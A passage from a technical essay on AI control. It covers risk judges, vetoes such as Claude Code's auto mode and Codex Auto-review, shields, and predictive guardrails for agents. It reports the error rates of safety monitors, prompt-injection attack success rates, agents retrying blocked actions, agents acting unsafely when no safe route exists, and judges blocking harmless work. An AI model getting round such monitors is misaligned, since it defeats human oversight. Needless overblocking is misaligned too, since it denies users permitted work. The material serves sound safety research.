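Random error does more damage to a strict order. Suppose Plan D also has zero risk but a reward of 6, so the planner should always pick it over Plan C. If the judge adds a tiny random amount to each verdict, C will look safer half the time, and the planner will pick it and lose 3 points. The average loss is 1.5 points, however small the noise. With ten equally safe plans, the planner would in effect choose among them at random. A penalty weight of 80 would still favour D unless the judge rated D riskier than C by more than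 0.0375.

A little slack fixes this. If the noise adds between 0 and 0.002 to each verdict, a slack of 0.002 restores the tie between C and D and still excludes B. The designer needs to know roughly how large the noise is, and the noise must be smaller than the differences in risk that matter.

Labels introduce unplanned slack, because options with the same label tie on safety and the planner chooses between them by reward. If the judge labels A medium and both B and C low, the planner picks B. If it labels all three low, the planner picks A. The amount of slack also depends on where the label boundaries fall. If "low" ends at 0.03, risks of 0.001 and 0.029 tie, but no reward can make up for the difference between 0.029 and 0.031.

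When the language model misses the danger in Plan A, A ties with C at zero estimated risk, and the planner chooses A for its higher reward. Changing the slack cannot correct this, because the planner already ranks the most dangerous plan among the safest.

### A dilemma about absolute rules

Philosophers face a similar difficulty with absolute moral rules, such as a ban on killing an innocent person whatever the benefits. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a rule applies when someone is unsure whether an act would break it.

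A rule that forbids any act with some chance of a violation would forbid almost everything, including driving a friend to the airport, which carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. But a rule that forbids only acts that are certain to cause a violation is useless, because almost nothing is certain.

Using a risk threshold as a compromise leads to a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates with two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting that skier will prevent it. The rule allows killing a deliberate attacker but never someone who is a threat by accident. Each skier has an independent chance p of being innocent, so the chance that at least one is innocent is 2p − p². With a threshold of 5% and p = 4%, each shot is permissible, but shooting both carries a 7.8% risk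 and is forbidden. It also seems absurd to allow two separate shots but forbid a single bullet that would kill both skiers.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the dilemma to every theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. A strict lexicographic order does better than an outright ban because it always permits the least risky option. But if every plan carries some risk, exact ties in risk are rare, so the task reward hardly ever matters. If Plan C had a risk of 0.0002 and postponing the migration had a risk of 0.0001, the planner would postpone it however much the company needed the new system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical".

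### Replies to the dilemma

A defender of thresholds could apply the limit to a whole series of acts, as a planner does when it tracks its remaining budget. Huemer objects that a court system that convicts only on overwhelming evidence will still punish some innocent people over millions of trials. Under such a limit, the standard of proof would also depend on how much risk the same jurors had accepted in earlier cases. Similarly, an agent that had used up its budget would have to refuse a migration no riskier than ones it had already carried out.

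Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, apply the threshold to each potential victim separately. Each skier then faces an acceptable risk, so shooting both is permissible. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war in different ways. With a threshold of 10%, the soldier may not shoot one person who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but may destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kill a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk.

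Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. From worst to best, the possible outcomes are breaking a promise, painting when you had promised nothing, enjoying the game freely, and keeping a promise. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, then for each outcome in this ranking, painting is at least as likely as the game to turn out at least that well, and for some outcomes it is more likely. Choosing the game would then be irrational on almost any view.

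The 50% figure depends on ranking a kept promise above every ordinary good. In the database case, avoiding harm does not count as a good of that rank, so the simple form of the argument sets no limit on risk short of certainty. Tarsney presents the threshold as a minimum and leaves room for stricter rules.

For the skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately, as a veto does. Shooting both with one bullet still counts as two choices if the marksman could have shot either one alone. If he can only shoot both or neither, he faces a single choice, and the rule forbids shooting. Tarsney accepts this odd result as a drawback. He argues that absolutists have to draw a line somewhere, because a series of small steps leads from taking a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people, to killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000.

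Other replies, such as *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017), keep the lexicographic order but remove the fanaticism by ignoring very small risks. But whether a risk is small enough to ignore can depend on how the outcomes are divided up, a problem that *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) calls partition sensitivity. If the planner ignores risks below 0.1%, it would count a 2% chance of losing some customer table but ignore the same danger described as a hundred separate 0.02% chances of losing particular tables.

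Martin Smith therefore suggests ignoring harms that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Merging outcomes adds their small probabilities together, but it doesn't make abnormal outcomes normal. A judge would then have to assess abnormality as well as probability, and could have blind spots about either.

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, one with probability p has weight pW, which is equivalent to a reward penalty. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) shows that ordinary expected utility can keep much of the absolute rule if the value of lesser goods has an upper limit.

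This version applies directly to a planner. If the designer caps the total task reward at 10 and sets the penalty weight at 1,000, no plan with a risk above 1% can beat a harmless plan with no reward. Plan C wins with 3 points, against −2 for B and −40 for A. Below 1%, trade-offs remain possible, so a plan with a reward of 10 and a risk of 0.5% would score 5 and beat C. The cap also makes a planner that is already close to it refuse nearly any gamble, because it gains almost nothing from doing better.

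## Vetoing single actions

A veto forbids any single action whose judged risk exceeds a threshold, whereas penalties, budgets and lexicographic orders compare whole policies. A higher reward can't make a forbidden action permissible. The planner chooses among the remaining actions by reward alone.

The designer can set the threshold on whatever scale the judge uses. *Trust No Tool* (2026), which deals with agents whose tools may return untrustworthy results, computes a score from the probabilities that a language model gives to the labels "low risk" and "high risk", much like the earlier ALLOW/BLOCK score. The guard rejects a tool call when the score reaches a threshold fitted to labelled examples. The fitting procedure rewards letting harmless calls run as well as stopping malicious ones, because otherwise a guard could do well by rejecting every call. The score doesn't have to be a calibrated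 probability of harm, because the examples show where on its scale the dangerous calls begin.

### Errors matter only when they cross the threshold

Suppose the agent treats each database plan as a single action and the threshold is 0.02. Plan C has no judged risk in any of these cases, so it passes.

| Judge | Judged risk of A | Judged risk of B | Plans that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
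| Correct | 0.05 | 0.01 | B, C | B |
| Risks halved | 0.025 | 0.005 | B, C | B |
| Risks cut to a third | 0.017 | 0.003 | A, B, C | A |
| Risks tripled | 0.15 | 0.03 | C | C |
| Random error, one possible set of verdicts | 0.02 | 0.04 | A, C | A |
| Blind spot for live migrations | 0 | 0.01 | A, B, C | A |

Halving the judge's risk estimates has no effect here, although it doubled the expected harm under a budget of 0.02. With a slightly larger error, Plan A passes the veto and the planner picks it every time. An error in the judge's estimates matters only if it moves a risk across the threshold, but it can then change the planner's choice completely.

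Plan B remains the choice as long as the judged risks are more than 0.4 times and at most twice the true ones. With a threshold of about 0.022, the judged risks could be up to 2.2 times too high or too low without changing the choice. No threshold allows a larger error in both directions, because Plan A is only five times as risky as Plan B.

Moving the threshold can have equally uneven effects. *POLAR* (2026), a safety system for agents that call tools, scores each plan by its least safe step, where 1 is safest. The 979 plans that passed its threshold of 0.80 had only four scores: 105 plans scored 0.81, 211 scored 0.855, 291 scored 0.99 and 372 scored 1. Raising the threshold to 0.81 would remove no plans, raising it to 0.85 would remove 105, and raising it to 0.90 would remove another 211. A judge that uses labels or round numbers would produce similar jumps, and a developer who tried only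 small changes might wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

### Pruning before the choice and blocking after it

Pruning removes forbidden actions before the planner compares its options. Blocking lets the planner choose freely and then stops the action if the judge rejects it. With pruning, the database planner compares only B and C, and picks B. With blocking, it picks A and the judge rejects it. The system can then ask the planner for another choice, which would be B, or switch to a fixed fallback such as C.

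*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) calls pruning "action masking" and describes two ways to substitute another action after blocking one. Action replacement runs either a random safe action or a prepared fallback. Action projection runs the safe action closest to the rejected one, which suits steering angles better than database commands, where closeness has no obvious meaning. In the paper's simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. All the methods were safe, but they relied on a check that could err only by rejecting safe actions, whereas a language-model judge also passes some unsafe ones.

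Pruning can reduce wasted search. In *Constraints-of-Thought*, Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a player's strategy for the board game Risk into constraints such as "Place 5 troops on Territory A". During Monte Carlo tree search, a program checked each candidate move against the current constraint before adding it to the tree. On 100 examples, compared with filtering the same number of candidates after they had been generated, pruning reduced the distance between the planner's troop placements and the correct ones from 0.86 to 0.75, and the time per example from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. The constraints expressed the player's intentions rather than a risk of harm, but pruning risky actions would reduce wasted search in the same way.

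A language-model judge slows pruning because it has to assess every candidate. If a search covers 1,000 candidate steps and each verdict takes one second, the verdicts alone take about 17 minutes. Blocking needs a verdict only on the chosen action. It also suits agents that propose one action at a time and have no list of candidates to prune.

Deleting forbidden steps from a finished plan creates another danger. Alrashedy and colleagues run a final check that removes invalid actions without repairing the plan, and they acknowledge that later actions may depend on the removed ones. If a similar filter deleted the copying step from Plan B, perhaps because that step duplicated customer data, the remaining steps would be the same as Plan A.

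### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used blocking veto. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode by default on every subscription plan. Fixed rules handle many routine actions, such as reading files, and a language-model judge reviews actions that could do more damage, including most shell commands.

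The judge works in two stages. It first answers yes or no with a single token, having been instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass at this stage. If the first answer is to block, the judge processes the same input again, reasons step by step and gives a final verdict. The second stage takes little extra computation because it is rarely needed and only the last instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the work from the first stage.

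The judge receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the judge to approve a bad action. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. So if the agent tries to cancel a job, the judge may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

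Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the explanations and tool results made the judge worse at handling agents that overstepped. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Auto mode has written rules instead of a numerical threshold. By default they block production deployments and migrations, so the judge should stop Plan A unless the user has specifically approved it. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the judge is supposed to refuse even if the user asks. The verdict therefore depends on both danger and permission, so a single probability of harm could not replace it.

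Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic measured these rates itself, and the real cases came from its own employees' sessions. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Whether it is worth using depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through one more dangerous action, so it is worth using unless a miss is more than about 800 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If one action in 100 is dangerous, that threshold falls to about 80.

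Most blocks can be mistaken even when the false alarm rate is low. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones in every 10,000, so 83% of the blocks would be mistaken. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from several widely used safety monitors occurred on safe runs.

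In the August 2026 comparison described earlier, which a research vendor ran for Anthropic, auto mode stopped 89% of the planted commands and the human testers stopped 13.6%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

The miss rate depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports an 81% miss rate in the first independent evaluation, which used deliberately ambiguous tasks instead of ordinary work.

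OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar veto called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can reach. A second model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in the other three. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping.

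A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much such a veto adds. Malicious instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Against recent Claude models, 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode and none with it, so the veto had very few successful attacks to prevent.

### Small risks over many actions

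Even a low error rate matters over a long task. If each of n harmless actions has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the probability of at least one wrongful block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With auto mode's false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, an average of 17 of those actions would be wrongly blocked.

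The same formula applies to the harm that a veto permits. Suppose the threshold is 0.5% and the judge is always right. An agent could take 200 actions that each carry a 0.5% risk without exceeding the threshold, and it would have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. Keeping the total risk to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.026% per action. This is roughly one fortieth of Plan B's risk, so the veto would block Plan B even if it were the only risky action in the task.

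These calculations assume that the outcomes of different actions are independent. If all 200 actions are safe unless the same backup is faulty, the harms would occur together, and the chance of any harm could be as low as 0.5%. The expected number of harmful actions would still be one, because a faulty backup would make many actions harmful.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed threshold with a risk budget shared across steps. The system subtracts the judged risk of each completed step from the budget and allows the next action only if its estimated risk fits within what remains. With a budget of 0.05, an agent could take ten actions with a risk of 0.005 each, but not an eleventh. To estimate the risk of the next action, the system samples several possible outputs and gives the worst ones the most weight.

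In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the material that agents read, the system cut the attackers' success rate from 45.5% to 13.95% for agents based on Llama3-70B. These agents' performance without an attack rose slightly. For agents based on Qwen2-72B, the attackers' success rate fell from 23.75% to 17.05%, hardly better than the 17.5% that a simpler defence achieved. The tests evaluated the whole system, including its rules for scoring each step, so they don't show how much the shared budget contributed.

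### What a block costs

A false alarm does little harm if the agent can try another way, as it usually can in Claude Code. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again, which also limits how often an agent can try to get a blocked action past the judge by repeating it.

If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million harmless actions. The twentieth false alarm would come after about 5,000 actions on average. But a retry often resembles the action the judge just rejected. If the judge wrongly flagged half of all retries, about one action in 1,000 would lead to three false alarms in a row, and a session of 200 actions would have an 18% chance of interrupting the user this way. Anthropic's documentation attributes most repeated blocks to missing information about the user's systems,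 which a retry alone would not supply.

Specific feedback makes a retry more useful. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that can return feedback to the agent, for example that a tool call lacks a user's ID. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including all the earlier feedback.

Agents don't always recover after a guardrail blocks an action. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 guardrails to a coding agent and examined 300 runs. In 55 of them, the user lost some useful work because of the guardrails. The main remaining problem was that the agent gave up on feasible tasks after being blocked.

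In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested vetoes on single actions and on whole tasks. Their best judge correctly classified 79.9% of 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. They then used it to guard an agent on 45 tasks, each of which had a safe solution and a tempting unsafe shortcut. Without the judge, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the judge, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, but safe completions stayed at 62.2%.

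The difference is two tasks out of 45, which could easily be due to chance. It is also smaller than the judge's accuracy on single actions would suggest. One reason is that the judge was much less accurate on actions from this kind of task than on the others. Another is that after an unsafe step is blocked, the agent still has to find the safe one.

### When no action passes

Suppose nobody is available to run the migration, so Plan C is impossible, and the judge overestimates every risk by a factor of ten. At a threshold of 0.02, the veto blocks both remaining plans. Krasowski and colleagues' safety guarantee requires at least one safe action in every state the system can reach, and here the judge identifies none.

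The planner could fall back on the action with the lowest judged risk, as a lexicographic order would. Here it would correctly choose Plan B, because the scale error preserves the order of the risks. But if both plans really were too dangerous, this fallback would run one of them anyway. The tree search in *Constraints-of-Thought* also avoids running out of moves by applying a different test when no candidate satisfies the current constraint. This is reasonable in a board game, but in a safety veto a looser second test could admit actions that the first was meant to exclude.

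Stopping is often safer than continuing, and an agent that stops before it touches the database does no damage. But stopping halfway through a migration may leave customers without a working system. A veto on single actions can cause this by allowing the first half of a migration and blocking the second. Shields address this problem by looking ahead.

Leaving the decision to the agent is risky. *AURA-Eval* compared scenarios in which an agent could fulfil the user's request safely with matching ones in which it could not. The most advanced models acted unsafely in 5–7% of scenarios when a safe way existed and in 27–40% when it did not. These tests did not involve a veto, but they suggest that agents propose dangerous actions more often when they cannot finish a task safely, which makes it more important that the judge catches them.

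Another option is to ask a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a small language model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. An operator sets one threshold by hand to suit the deployment, which may take trial and error. Asking works only if people review requests carefully, and they may review whole plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to run single actions. Some of the plan rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety.

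An unattended agent has no person to ask about a blocked action. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run when the number of denials reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the agent instead continues without the blocked action. Claude Code also denies an action when the judge returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, so a technical fault can block a harmless action.

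## Shields that look ahead

An agent can pass a veto at every step of a plan and still reach a point where no safe action remains. Suppose the company will switch off the old database server tonight, and the agent has a backup but no time to make another.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Start (old database running, backup available) | Load the backup onto the new server | Copied |
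| Start | Delete the backup to free disk space | No backup |
| No backup | Begin converting the live database | Half converted |
| Half converted | Finish the conversion | Done or Lost |
| Half converted | Undo the conversion | No backup or Lost |
| Copied | Convert the copy | Done |
| Done | Stop | Done |

"Lost" means the customer records are gone. Neither deleting the backup nor beginning the conversion destroys live records, so a veto that checks only each action's immediate result allows both. Once the database is half converted, both remaining actions could destroy the records, and the veto blocks them. Doing nothing is no better, because the only data is on a server that is about to shut down.

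A capable judge might flag the deletion anyway, because it can predict what might follow. A shield works out the consequences from a map of states and actions, so it doesn't need the judge to predict them.

### Working backwards from harm

The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* needs a safety rule and a model of the environment. The rule describes what must never happen and can cover a sequence of events, such as a valve closing less than three seconds after it opens. The model lists the states that can follow each action. It doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

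The algorithm then treats the task as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks the worst possible outcome. It looks for W, the set of states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule:

1. Start with every state that does not itself break the rule.
2. Remove each state in which every action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The remaining set is W.
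4. In each state in W, allow only the actions whose possible next states are all in W.

For the database, the set starts with every state except Lost. The first pass removes Half converted, because both of its actions could lead to Lost. The second pass removes No backup, because its only action leads to Half converted. The shield therefore forbids deleting the backup, which comes two steps before the first action that could destroy records.

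The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, the tank holds at most 97 litres a second later, so a check that looks only one second ahead would allow it. But the tank could overflow before the valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

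The paper proves that the agent never breaks the rule, but only as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. It also proves that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

A shield may also have to stay in place after training. If it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones and the learner receives the ordinary reward for the result, that reward does not train the learner to stop proposing unsafe actions.

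### Allowing some risk

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely. Of the three original migration plans, it would allow only Plan C. In many problems every policy carries some risk, so no strict shield can exist for them.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Let p(s, a) be the probability of eventual harm if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible, and let p_min(s) be the lowest such probability in that state. The shield allows an action if

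δ × p(s, a) ≤ p_min(s),

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything passes. If nobody can run the migration and Plan C drops out, the safest option is Plan B at 0.01, and Plan A at 0.05 passes when δ is at most 0.2. If Plan C is available, p_min is zero, and the shield allows only Plan C at any δ above zero.

Like a strict lexicographic order, this relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action, and a constant scale error does not affect it. However, it allows the safest action even when that action is very dangerous.

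Calculating these probabilities for a whole environment is often infeasible. Jansen and colleagues leave out everything that affects only the reward, which made their models of the arcade game Pac-Man and of a robot warehouse at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. They learn from observation how the other moving agents behave. The resulting probabilities are exact for the model, so their validity depends only on how good the model is.

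### Limits on the guarantee

As with a veto, a threshold on each decision does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that passes three points in a row. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one that causes harm with probability 0.1. At the third, a 0.1 risk of harm is unavoidable.

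The lowest possible total risk is 0.1. Taking the first risky action and then behaving safely gives 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 allows this, since half of 0.19 is less than 0.1, and it allows the second risky action for the same reason. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With 20 optional risks, the shield would still allow every one, and the total would reach 0.89. A fixed limit of ε = 0.2 on each decision fails in the same way, because the shield ignores the risk that the agent has already taken.

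Tracking past risk helps, but it isn't enough. Suppose the wind blows a drone left or right with equal probability, and each side has a tempting shortcut that always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side meets the limit, but a policy that takes the shortcut on both sides always crashes.

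When the drone is on the left, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done on the right. If it allows both shortcuts, it is unsafe. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that met the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, so no shield design can always enforce the limit and also allow every policy that meets it. They propose three compromises:

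| Shield | Assumption or choice | Left shortcut | Right shortcut | Highest possible crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The policy is as safe as possible on the other side. | Allowed | Allowed | 1 |
| Pessimistic | The policy is as dangerous as possible on the other side. | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Saturated (one of many) | The shield decides in advance where to allow risk. | Allowed | Blocked | 0.5 |

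A saturated shield can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as a strict shield, and the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield by adding recorded choices one at a time and keeping each only if the shield stays safe. This may take a very large number of records. The shield also has to stay fixed during a run, because switching shields partway can produce an unsafe policy even if each shield is safe.

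Another solution, proposed by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is to make the agent assign a risk allowance to each possible next state before it knows which one will occur. The average over those states may not exceed the agent's current allowance. The drone could assign an allowance of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which gives the shield information it could not observe before. They prove that the total risk then stays within the limit and that, under some technical conditions, the agent can earn almost as much reward as under any safe policy.

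### Shields built on learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also drop the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability from samples and build the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds in the real environment if all the ranges contain the true values. The designer chooses the confidence level for this condition.

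This caution requires a lot of data. Suppose Plan B's method has worked in 100 trial migrations without a loss. The 95% confidence interval they use for the chance of a loss still reaches 3.6%, so a shield with a 2% limit would block the plan. Bringing the upper end below 2% would take 183 trials without a loss, and more in a larger model, where all the intervals together must share the 5% chance of error. Samples alone also can't prove that an outcome is impossible. The designer has to know which transitions can occur, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition could have.

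In simulations that included Pac-Man and a grid world, shields built on single best estimates often missed the required level of safety when data was limited. The cautious shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward at first, and with very few samples it was sometimes impossible to build such a shield.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is updated while the agent is learning. If the risk of an action is somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Blocking the action may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would narrow the range, while allowing it provides that data but may exceed the limit. The shield also doesn't account for past risk, so it doesn't guarantee a limit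 on total risk.

In both papers, the ranges represent uncertainty about which state comes next. The designer still has to specify which states are harmful, and collecting more samples won't correct an error in that specification.

### Labelling states as unsafe

A language model can supply that specification by labelling states as safe or unsafe. The model-written cost function described earlier could do this, since it returns 0 or 1 for each observation. The shield then treats every label as correct, and because it looks ahead, a wrong label also affects its decisions in other states.

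Suppose the judge wrongly labels Copied as unsafe because that state duplicates customer data. The shield removes Copied from the safe set, and then removes Start, because the only other action from Start leads to No backup. With this one error, the shield finds no safe way to do the task and fails before the agent has done anything. A veto with the same error would be worse here, because it would block the copy and allow the agent to delete the backup.

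False alarms are especially likely to block long paths. If the judge wrongly flags each harmless state with an independent probability of 2%, a path of 50 harmless states is open only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). With three such paths that share no states, the chance that at least one is open rises to 74%. But if all the routes to the goal pass through one state, a false alarm on that state blocks every route.

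A designer can collect the labels before the agent starts, so there may be time to request each one several times. Taking a majority vote of three independent labels reduces the error rate from 2% to about 0.12%, and a 50-state path is then open 94% of the time.

If the judge misses an unsafe state, the shield no longer blocks paths through it. For example, if the judge fails to label Lost as unsafe, perhaps because the server reports a normal shutdown, the safe set contains every state and the shield allows the agent to delete the backup. The proof still holds for those labels, even though the records are gone. In a large environment, even a low miss rate can leave a dangerous shortcut open. With 50 separate shortcuts and a 2% chance of missing each one, the shield has a 64% chance of leaving at least one open.

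Graded labels reduce the effect of a single mistake, but small overestimates add up. If the judge gives each of 50 harmless states a 0.2% risk, the path appears to have a total risk of 9.5%, and a shield with a 5% limit blocks it.

The number of labels is also a problem. With ten possible actions at each step, looking six steps ahead can involve labelling a million states. Designers can reduce the number by grouping similar states, but then one wrong label affects the whole group.

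### Writing the rule

A language model can instead translate general instructions into exact rules for a particular situation. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that does this. The designer writes a few broad rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". GPT-4o uses these and a map of the robot's surroundings to generate constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In one example, the robot must never go to a certain person, and if it enters a doorway it must leave again. An ordinary program then checks the robot's whole plan against these constraints and replaces the plan if it violates them.

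The language model that writes RoboGuard's constraints never receives the user's request, which makes it harder to manipulate. In simulations, an attack that rewrites harmful requests until the robot's planner accepts them succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could observe the internal state of both RoboGuard and the map succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed all the safe tasks.

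The program enforces the constraints exactly, so the remaining failures come from the constraints or from the map. In a test on one group of environments, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the language model reasoned step by step before writing each constraint, and 12.8% when it didn't. In one set of constraints written without reasoning, the model left out the rule about the person and needlessly banned the doorway altogether.

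RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In a physical test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained nobody, so RoboGuard had no constraint protecting anyone. It added a constraint as soon as the robot detected a person. If the robot's sensors had missed the person, the check would have allowed the robot to drive to the person's location.

### Predicting consequences

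An agent that operates a computer usually has no complete map of states, so a language model may have to predict what an action will lead to. In SafePred (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the current screen, the proposed action, the task and a list of safety policies. It predicts the next screen and describes the longer-term effect on the task, without simulating each step in between. It then lists the policies that the action would violate. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan.

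One example is an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get a project running. The change solves the immediate problem, but other software on the computer depends on the old version and stops working.

SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the safety policies from 87.0% to 99.0% on one benchmark and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another. The agent also completed more tasks. SafePred's explanations and revised plans probably account for much of the improvement, because better recognition of dangerous actions can't explain all of it. On the second benchmark, SafePred classified 90.6% of single actions correctly, compared with 89.5% for the best guard that doesn't predict consequences, and it raised false alarms on 4.5% of safe actions.

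The evidence on delayed harm is limited. On the first benchmark's long-term risks, the unguarded agent already complied in 93.2% of tasks, so the increase to 100% amounts to about three tasks. Results also depend on the quality of the predictor, as smaller open models often classified reasonable exploration as high risk and blocked too much.

### Do predictions make agents safer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested SafePred's style of prediction in three settings that varied how much the agent relied on it. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked each proposed action, and if the predicted risk was high, it blocked the action and prompted the agent for another.

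Four models acted as agents in two environments. One is digital office work with rules about access to tools and information, scored from 0 to 100 for safety and for completion. The other has simulated household tasks, with results reported as percentages. Each cell below gives the results with no prediction, optional prediction and the gate, in that order.

| Agent | Office safety | Office completion | Household tasks completed safely (%) | Household tasks completed (%) |
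|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

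The gate improved the office safety score for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, although GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less work. In the household, it clearly helped only Gemini, and small differences there may be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion fell by 5.5 points when predictions were optional, but it never requested one, so the content of the predictions can't have caused the fall.

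Optional predictions had little benefit. In the office tasks, agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. The gate also increased the average number of tokens per task about sixfold in the office and threefold in the household.

The pattern was similar when Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and used Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash to make the predictions. The gate raised the office safety score by about 3 to 4 points and slightly reduced completion, while optional predictions lowered safety.

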